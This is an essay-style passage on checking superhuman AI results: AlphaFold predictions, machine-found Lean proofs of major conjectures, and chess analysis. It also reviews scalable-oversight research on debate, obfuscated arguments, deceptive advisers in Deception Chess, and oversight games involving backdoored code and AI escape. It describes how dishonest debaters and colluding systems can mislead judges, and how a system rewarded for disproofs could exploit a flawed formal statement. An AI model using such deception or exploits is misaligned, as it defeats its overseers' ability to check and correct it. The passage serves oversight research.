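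The confidence score also comes from the same network as the prediction, so both can be wrong at once. In one of the methods that Chakravarty and colleagues tested on fold switchers, about 30% of the predicted shapes matched neither known fold. Selecting only the highest-ranked shapes made this worse, raising the proportion to nearly 70%.

A person can directly check some features of a predicted structure, such as whether two atoms overlap or two positive charges sit side by side. Masters and colleagues recommend quick checks of this kind, followed by physical simulations. People can check each of these steps, but passing them all shows only that a shape is possible, not that the protein takes it, so the steps don't break the prediction itself into parts a person can check.

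Experiments can settle that question without explaining the model's reasoning. Crystallographers often need a good first guess to work out a structure from X-ray data, and a guess that is badly wrong won't fit the data. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where an AlphaFold prediction worked after every guess based on known structures had failed. The Foldit players' model of the monkey virus enzyme passed the same kind of test. In drug discovery, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches in which AlphaFold2's predicted structures led to about as many new binding molecules as experimental structures did, and of similar quality.

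Experiments are too slow to check more than a small share of the predicted structures, of which Biohub's atlas alone contains 1.1 billion. For nearly all of them, a user can judge a prediction only by its confidence score and the model's record on proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured. That record is least informative for proteins unlike any in the training data, where a prediction would also be most useful.

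## Machine-made mathematical proofs and their human readers

AlphaFold gives its users a structure and a confidence score, but no chain of steps to show that the structure is right. A formal proof consists entirely of such steps. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that mathematicians use software. In 2026 AI systems began producing formal proofs of famous conjectures that nobody had proved. These proofs break superhuman results down completely, so Li's idea of a result that can't be broken into small enough steps doesn't apply to them.

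Decomposing a proof into steps can let people check that it is valid, survey it as a whole, and understand why the claim is true. These three benefits are easy to confuse. Take the claim that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$. One proof tries each remainder that $n$ can leave when divided by 6. The results are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. Every step is valid, and the proof is short enough for a person to survey. If it had needed a billion cases instead of six, it would still have been valid, but nobody could have surveyed it. The six-case proof doesn't show why the claim is true, but a second proof does. It rewrites $n^3 - n$ as $(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$. Among three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so their product is divisible by 6. Someone who understands this can also guess that the product of four consecutive numbers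 is divisible by 24.

### What a proof checker establishes

Most of the formal proofs of 2026 are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and instructions for building its proof. Lean expands the instructions into a proof with every inference written out, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against fixed rules. A bug elsewhere in Lean may stop it from building a proof, but only a bug in the kernel could make Lean accept an invalid one. Anyone can guard against such a bug by writing another kernel and running it on the same proof.

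Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to reading such claims, mentions a kernel bug that Lean's developers had to fix. But a more common problem is that the code proves something other than what readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena counts around 38 cases in which the code never states the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

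### Known ideas in unexpected places

In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists this first among the year's breakthroughs. The conjecture is about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For instance, 65 is both $1^2 + 8^2$ and $4^2 + 7^2$, so a point deep inside a large grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes all these distances one unit. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid, but the AI found some that do. Specialists already knew the number theory behind them but hadn't expected it to be useful here.

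The quasi-Riemann hypothesis followed in October. The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at negative even numbers, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always ½, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that it always stays below some fixed number smaller than 1. If $\theta$ is the smallest such limit, the count of primes up to $x$ differs from its expected value by roughly $x^\theta$. For $x = 10^{20}$, that is about $10^{10}$ if $\theta$ is 0.5 and $10^{18}$ if it is 0.9.

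Number theorists had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. They found none when they worked through OpenAI's proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Both results fit the second source of superhuman ability that Schut and colleagues describe, a new way of reasoning over knowledge people already have. They support the view that the advantage is speed and breadth, because an expert who had tried the right combination could have worked through it. But experts had misjudged where to look, and more time wouldn't necessarily have corrected that. Similarly, the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero often knew the idea but had dismissed it too early.

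### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from the same October release, did contain something new. The conjecture concerns lists of equations of the form

$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p,$$

where the arithmetic wraps around at $p$, as hours do on a clock. If some assignment satisfies every equation, it's easy to find one: guess one variable, work out the others from it, and try the next guess if that fails. According to the conjecture, the problem becomes very hard as soon as the best assignment satisfies only 99% of the equations. For large enough $p$, even finding an assignment that satisfies 1% is then NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve a vast family of problems for which nobody knows one.

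Proofs of this kind translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into a list of equations. They write a proposed solution in a very redundant code, so that comparing a few entries is likely to reveal an error. In the Hadamard code, a message of $k$ bits becomes a table with one entry for every string of $k$ bits. Each entry records whether its string has an even or odd number of 1s in the places where the message has a 1.

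A noise test compares an entry with the entry for a slightly altered string and expects them to agree. Suppose each bit of the string flips with probability 1%, and the message contains $w$ 1s. The two entries then agree with probability

$$\frac{1 + 0.98^{\,w}}{2},$$

which is 99% for $w = 1$ but only 57% for $w = 100$. Most correctly written Hadamard tables therefore fail the test. Tables in another standard code, the long code, pass it, but they are enormous. A message of 5 bits takes 32 entries in the Hadamard code and more than four billion in the long code.

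Earlier attempts on the conjecture used these two codes and got stuck. OpenAI's model found a new code based on a tree. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, describes it as "Hadamard with a noise test" in the abstract of a talk posted by Aaronson (2026). Judging by the name, it keeps the Hadamard code's structure while passing a test that the ordinary version fails. She also picks out two smaller ideas of independent interest, a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one and a trick with harmonic numbers. Her recorded talk explains the construction and how it avoids the older codes' limitations, but ends before the soundness analysis, which has to show that an assignment can satisfy many equations only if the original problem has a solution.

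OpenAI's written proof was hard to read, so Moshkovitz studied it with an OpenAI model and other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. She gave her first talks on it about three weeks after the release. Aaronson, who is married to her, thinks she probably understands the proof as well as anyone does. The tree-based code is the clearest example so far of an idea that came from a machine and that experts lacked. People understood it within weeks, but they were specialists with years of preparation and a model's help.

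In late October OpenAI's model also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, solving the logic problem 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $c^n$ steps in the worst case, for some $c$ greater than 1. The model found an algorithm that takes roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

steps. For a million variables, ignoring constants, this cuts the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 269,000. The saving grows slowly but without limit, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. When Aaronson reported the refutation, he added that new results kept coming even as researchers struggled to digest the earlier ones.

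In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no very large advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no problems with random inputs. Aaronson wrote that he didn't yet understand the proof but believed it, because it had a machine-checked Lean certificate and other experts had gone over it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition of the proof.

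### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. He published it only as Lean code, with 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The last five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis, another wording of it, and three versions of the corresponding claim for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

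The basic quantity in the argument is a sum over primes and their powers:

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For $y = 10$, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute 9.11 to the sum, and $G(10)$ is about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, $G(y)$ stays within roughly $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of $\log 2\pi$, which is about 1.84. A zero with real part 0.6 would make $G(y)$ swing by an amount that grows like $y^{0.6}$. At $y = 10^{20}$, $y^{0.6}$ is 100 times $\sqrt{y}$.

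Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the proof into three parts:

1. Arithmetic. Certain weighted combinations of sums like $G$ never rise above $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, for any small $\varepsilon$, anywhere in a range from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$. Such ranges exist however large $Y$ has to be.
2. Analysis. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would eventually break this bound, so there is none.
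3. Reflection. Nontrivial zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is ½. With none on the right, there can be none on the left.

The analysis and reflection are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in the arithmetic. The arithmetic is based on Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous statement about curves by using polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this property. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way to turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the prime sum, so a sum up to a million needs around a thousand lifts.

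The ingredients were therefore known, but using so many lifts in a row was not an obvious extension of anything people had done. It's too early to say whether this is a new concept or a very bold combination of old ones. Alpöge believes mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and he doesn't think the proof's length is a sign of deep machine concepts. In his words, "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). On that view, the proof is so long because neither people nor Claude yet had the idea that would shorten it.

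Volunteers checked the code within a day. Sutherland (2026) recorded in a log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that by the first evening every file had compiled without errors and Lean's kernel had accepted every module. The five theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a kernel written independently in another programming language, accepted the full proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes. Two older programs couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions. A third ran out of its allotted steps in five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

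On 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria, taken from Xena:

- The formal statement is correct.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one.
- The finished proof is valid.

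For the third, volunteers put the statements in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that these were exactly the theorems Alpöge's code proves. For the fourth, the volunteers ran the kernels on an inert copy of the finished proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of the kernels also come with a proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

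The copy is about 62 gigabytes of text. Turing's clerk, reading one character per second without sleeping, would need nearly 2,000 years to read it. The proof was therefore as certain as any in mathematics before a person could have checked it by reading it.

### Who has read the proof

Maier also reports that a prose version of the proof ran past 250,000 pages, a figure that soon reached headlines. Readers could easily take this for the length of the proof, but it describes an automatic write-up that Alpöge generated to amuse himself and never published. Its first theorem opened by noting that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. The proof itself is the Lean code, and that shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two much shorter versions of it:

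| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time at 1,000 lines a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17 million | 47 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 10 months |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 11 weeks |

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a compact edition of the proof that is less than half a percent of the original's length and proves the same five theorems. It reports that six proof-checking kernels accepted this edition after a five-hour run. The edition meant for readers is four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need to see connections that a kernel doesn't require. Shortening a proof therefore doesn't always make it easier for a person to follow.

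McBurnett wrote on 30 November that no human had read through the original. At the pace in the table, someone who had started the compact edition the day it came out would have reached about line 10,000 by early December. Most people have instead been reading prose accounts, which AI systems largely drafted under a mathematician's direction. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day, and later a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust.

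These accounts explain the analysis much better than the arithmetic. In 265 pages, Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation and also leaves the arithmetic bound unproved. The Lean code proves everything, so these omissions show how far people had followed the proof after twelve days, not gaps in the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, said in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

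The prose accounts also lack the code's guarantee of correctness, because Lean's kernel checks only the code. Claude, Codex and Gemini helped to write Rubinstein's account, which is a working draft. A reader could misunderstand why a correct proof works. The remedy is to link each passage of prose to the Lean theorem it explains, as Naskręcki's atlas does, but a person still has to judge whether the two match.

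### The lines that people must read

No program can determine whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about. According to the README of Sernau's repository, *grh-lean*, anyone who wants to trust the result should read the file of statements, the five theorems and the list of axioms, then build or replay the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines, including Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

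According to that definition, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, and $s$ is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is ½. The statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers, because the function is zero at −2.

The clause about 1 was missing from the first formal statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction happens to assign it a value there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built the construction, describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) how they overlooked this point until two other mathematicians noticed. Had the assigned value been 0, the function would have had a zero at 1, where the real part isn't ½, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. A system rewarded for settling famous conjectures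 could then have "disproved" this one without doing any real mathematics, and every kernel would have accepted the result. The value is in fact about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

Reading the 24 lines isn't quite enough, because they use terms that Mathlib defines elsewhere. The original and shortened proofs also rely on different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the versions and found identical top-level definitions but some differences in lower-level ones, and that he hadn't formally checked whether the two are equivalent. Experts have studied the definition of the zeta function carefully, so a serious problem is very unlikely. Still, the human share of the work is small here only because others had spent years defining the necessary terms, and no such library exists for claims about a new drug or an economic policy.

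### Digestion and the meaning of "proof"

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, thinks mathematics should now give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for what he calls proof digestion. This means explaining results, refereeing them and giving each one "its right proof rather than its first proof", which he considers the most valuable part of the process. McBurnett, who quotes him, adds that Tao finds AI's record as an explainer "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivialities and rushes through the interesting parts. The first theorem in Alpöge's unpublished write-up had both faults.

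De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that an unintelligible derivation isn't a proof in the full sense. For most of history, proving a theorem required a grasp of the ideas that make it true, and a proof could pass those ideas on. It also let readers check the result instead of taking someone's word for it. They admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that the usual reason given for relying on them anyway is that someone could in principle formalize them. But they don't think a formal version can replace the intelligible one.

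A skeptic with a large computer doesn't have to trust Anthropic about the Riemann proof, because they can check it with con-leche in a few minutes. They do have to trust the checker, but it is more reliable than other people's reading, which any mathematician trusts when citing a long theorem outside their own field.

Intelligible arguments can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the code that proved the theorem, which nobody had read, mathematicians were discussing another claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages for human readers, without AI. McBurnett reports that some ninety people, helped by coding agents, translated the text into Lean, and that 293 of its statements turned out to be false as printed. One essential step was also equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the text did not prove the hypothesis.

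De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger as a claim about what mathematicians want from a proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that needed only the versions Alpöge proved became unconditional on 20 November, whether or not anyone understood the proofs. But someone trying to prove a related theorem needs the ideas behind them. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to many more zeta functions, assuming three published theorems hold. Its work shows that a person or a machine could reuse the method, but not how much of the method the people involved understood.

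A proof can also become easier to understand over time. Moshkovitz could explain the tree-based code a few weeks after OpenAI released an almost unreadable proof, though the Lean code for the theorem hadn't changed. If a derivation counts as a proof only once people understand it, the Unique Games Conjecture became a theorem at different times for different people during October and November. It seems clearer to call all these results proved and ask separately who understands them. To test this understanding, researchers could give mathematicians who have studied an exposition several variants of the theorem, some true and some false. Before running any code, the mathematicians would predict which variants the same method can prove and where it fails for the others.

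## Checking by slower human steps, and what it costs

Lean's kernel can check a huge proof in minutes because every step has to follow a fixed rule. Chess has no such rules for deciding when a position is good, so anyone confirming an engine's choice has to look at positions and judge them. In one puzzle from the grandmaster experiment, AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5 to lure Black's pawn to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. Suppose a person wants to confirm, by looking ten plies ahead, that bishop to g5 is White's best move.

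### Thirty-three years for one move

With about 35 legal moves at each turn, ten plies lead to $35^{10}$, or about 2.8 quadrillion, final positions. Judging them all at ten seconds each would take almost 900 million years.

Most of that work is unnecessary. In the earlier example, where White chooses between moves A and B, a checker must examine both positions after B to prove that B is better, but only one after A, because the reply that leaves White a 30% chance is enough to rule A out.

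At ten plies the saving is enormous. To show that the bishop move gets White at least a certain result, the checker follows one good White move at each turn but every Black reply. Black has five turns, so this part of the proof ends in $35^5$ positions. To show that no other move gets White more, the checker follows every White move but only one good Black answer, which gives another $35^5$. The two parts have one line in common, so the total is

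$$2 \times 35^5 - 1 \approx 105 \text{ million},$$

or roughly $2b^{d/2}$ for $b$ choices per turn and an even depth $d$. At ten seconds each, one person would need 33 years without a break. The world's 2,000 grandmasters, working eight hours a day, could share the job and finish in 18 days. Deep Blue could examine that many positions in less than a second.

Even this estimate favors the checker, because it assumes that somebody, presumably the engine, has already pointed out the good move at every turn. Two more plies multiply the work by 35, so one person would need nearly 1,200 years to check twelve plies, about the average depth of Deep Blue's search. Ten seconds per position is also more realistic for a grandmaster than for most people. A strong amateur who needed fifteen minutes per position, the time in de Groot's comparison with Euwe, would take about 3,000 years to check just ten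 plies.

### Following one line instead of the tree

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to avoid most of this work. Two equally strong AI systems commit to answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that moving the bishop to g5 gives White a good position, and the other, Bob, denies it. Bob plays the reply he considers most damaging instead of listing all 35, Alice answers with White's best continuation, and so on. After ten plies, the judge has seen one line and has one final position to evaluate, which might take a couple of minutes in all. If Bob thinks another first move is better, he can play it for White while Alice takes Black.

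One line of play can stand for the whole game tree because each debater chooses the moves that hurt the other most. If Bob plays perfectly, he will refute Alice's claim when it is false, and nothing he tries will work when it is true. Irving and colleagues point out that a novice can't judge a Go move by AlphaZero, but can judge a debate about it in which two copies of AlphaZero play the game to the end, because the novice only has to count the score.

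They also proved a general result. Write $H$ for the judge's procedure, $q$ for the question and $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the debaters' statements. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1,$$

which means that she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge says yes. Suppose the judge's time and the number of statements are polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Formulas of this kind then cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge working alone could answer only questions in the much easier class P, and with a single adviser who proposes solutions, only those in NP.

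Their example outside games is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks how many of them are below 500,000. Whatever she answers, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong. Bob picks that half and they split it again. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

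*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a logic circuit with $s$ two-input gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate. The unpruned ten-ply chess tree fits this form if the question about each final position is whether it is good enough for White. The circuit has about 2.8 quadrillion gates, so the limit is about 55 bits. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate. The other, Bob, names one that he says is wrong, and the judge compares that gate with its two inputs, which requires evaluating at most two final positions. But the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, and Alice's written answer would have 2.8 quadrillion entries.

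### The judge still has to evaluate the last position

Suppose the debate follows the line in which White loses the queen but stands better because Black's king is vulnerable. A judge who counts material would rule for Bob. A grandmaster can see why that is wrong, but a weaker player might not. If the network could evaluate the position correctly but no human could, the debate would save the judge 33 years of reading but end in a position the judge can't evaluate, because following the line doesn't supply the missing concept.

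Alice could offer to play on until the rules of chess decide the game, which would take a few more minutes and would settle the matter if White's advantage is large. But games between strong engines often end in draws, and a slightly better move may not change the result. Suppose the bishop move raises White's expected score from 0.53 to 0.55, and half of all games are draws. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,500 games from each position. A judge who relied on those games would be trusting a track record without checking the reasons for the move.

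Most questions outside games never reach a point where a winner can be determined by rule, and some debates will run out of time. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too long to settle. In a debate limited to 100 moves, Alice could claim that settling the question will take more than 100, then try to delay the result while Bob tries to win quickly. If she succeeds, the judge learns that the answer depends on arguments deeper than the debate could reach, which is much better than reaching a wrong verdict with confidence.

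They also considered a judge who doesn't know the concepts in dispute. In their example, the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, and narrow the dispute to whether one statement about "functors" and "left adjoints" follows from three others. A judge who doesn't know these terms may still be able to see whether the logic works. This is a good answer for mathematics, where the form of the statements settles the dispute. But the form of "Black's king is vulnerable" doesn't settle whether it is true, so the judge has to know what vulnerable kings look like.

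### Flaws that neither debater can find

The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters never miss a good reply. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that this assumption caused serious trouble in trials with human debaters and judges. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

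Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test proves that it has smaller factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that there is no prime factor below $X$, none above it, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater might be able to explain why factoring is so much harder than testing. They found no similar reply to their physics arguments.

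The same thing could happen in chess. Suppose Alice's network correctly rates White's position highly after the bishop move, but Alice can't find the continuation that shows why. Bob claims that none of White's first 17 continuations leads to an advantage, and that none of the other 18 does. Alice is sure he is wrong somewhere but doesn't know which claim to challenge. She may lose because the debate requires a line of play and she has only a judgment of the position.

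Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. After ten of these, about five will be false, so he has plenty of false premises to argue from, and nobody knows which they are. Spot checks don't help much, because if one step in 1,000 is flawed, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Honest arguments can look the same, because they too may be long and depend on every step being right. In some honest arguments from the trials, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to reach the right verdict.

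Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to experts' concepts. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can verify step by step. The expert's concepts make the reasoning short, and long experience may be why the expert trusts them. Translated into lay steps, the argument can become so long and so differently organized that even the expert can't find an error in it. This is a problem for the factored cognition hypothesis as well as for debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if it is small compared with the computation used to train the debaters, or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

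### Two repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument. The honest debater then needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person could supervise an AI drafting a contract by reading a few sentences of it. In the chess example, Alice would list all 105 million final positions with a verdict on each. Bob would search the list for a mistake, and the judge would check only the entry Bob disputes.

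An engine could easily produce such a list, but the written argument has to be one that people could approve through careful, possibly very long analysis. If the verdicts come from a network's judgment and no person can tell whether they are right, looking at the disputed entry doesn't help.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid the long list by having Bob estimate probabilities instead of looking for the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins. When Alice's argument is obfuscated, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and Alice can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable because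 she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat correct arguments if they are delicate. Suppose Alice has to show that White stands well after each of Black's 35 replies, and Bob gives each of these subclaims a 98% probability. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all 35 are true is $0.98^{35}$, or just under half. Even if every subclaim is true, Alice can't win this way unless she can show that 98% is too low. She does better where White has several ways to succeed. If White has three independent continuations, each with a 90% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%.

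An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the conclusion. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can find a stable argument. If she can't, the protocol rejects her claim, so it sometimes rejects a true answer but doesn't accept a false one because of an unstable argument. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability, and says that the protocol "mitigates" the obfuscated arguments problem. That seems the right word, since a chess position in which White wins only by a string of exact moves is a natural example of an unstable argument.

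### What happens with real judges

*Deception Chess* reports an informal test of whether a weak player can use advice from stronger players who may be lying. In the first game, a player rated very roughly 800–900 faced a program with an estimated rating of 1200–1300. He had three advisers rated about 1500–1600, one honest and two secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had mostly given good advice to build trust, and the program's position collapsed before the liar betrayed him. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was a serious mistake. The liar talked the player out of it by warning of a danger that the liar thought was made up but was in fact real.

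The player said it was much easier to evaluate suggested moves than to think of good ones. The second game was less encouraging. A beginner had three advisers rated about 1900, two of whom were lying. He lost after capturing a rook and leaving his queen undefended. The honest adviser had called the capture a horrible blunder, but time was short. The advisers found it hard to discuss lines more than a move or two long with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. The beginner also misread chess notation. People who oversee a much stronger system will probably be confused about basic things too, so his confusion isn't necessarily a flaw in the experiment. The organizer never held a third game, so these results are anecdotes.

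Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees affects the overseer's success. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. They then modeled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so three links that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall success rate of only 51%.

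For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and the best number of links, they estimated these rates of success:

| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

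The Elo formula predicts that a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent will score 9%, and oversight did hardly better than that in two of the games. Debate's much higher success rate should be compared with the 50% that a judge would get by guessing between two answers. More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters oppose each other, and they warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Their models are also well behind those of late 2026, and the success rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

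*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The researchers asked 507 non-experts about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. In one condition, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In another, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions.

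| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant. So debate helped people, but a single adviser didn't. Their 57.6% accuracy is only a little better than guessing, though, and they started below 50%, so much of the gain came from correcting mistaken beliefs. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that fall.

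People also respond to how a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which changes in presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whichever side was right.

Some errors by judges would be tolerable if more rounds of checking could catch them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these are 20% and 5%, a false claim survives one round at most 25% of the time and five independent rounds less than 0.1% of the time. But rounds are not independent if the same missing concept causes every error. A judge who doesn't see that Black's king is vulnerable will probably get the position wrong all five times,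 and so will a panel of judges who lack the same concept.

### When an AI judge benefits

Because people are slow and expensive, developers often have a weaker AI system do the judging, and several studies from 2026 examine when this works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

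Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings where debate failed, judges tended to summarize the critic's objection as one more opinion. In those where it worked, the critic gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. With only five pairings, this pattern could easily be due to the choice of models, but it fits the theory, which requires a flaw that the critic can find and the judge can recognize.

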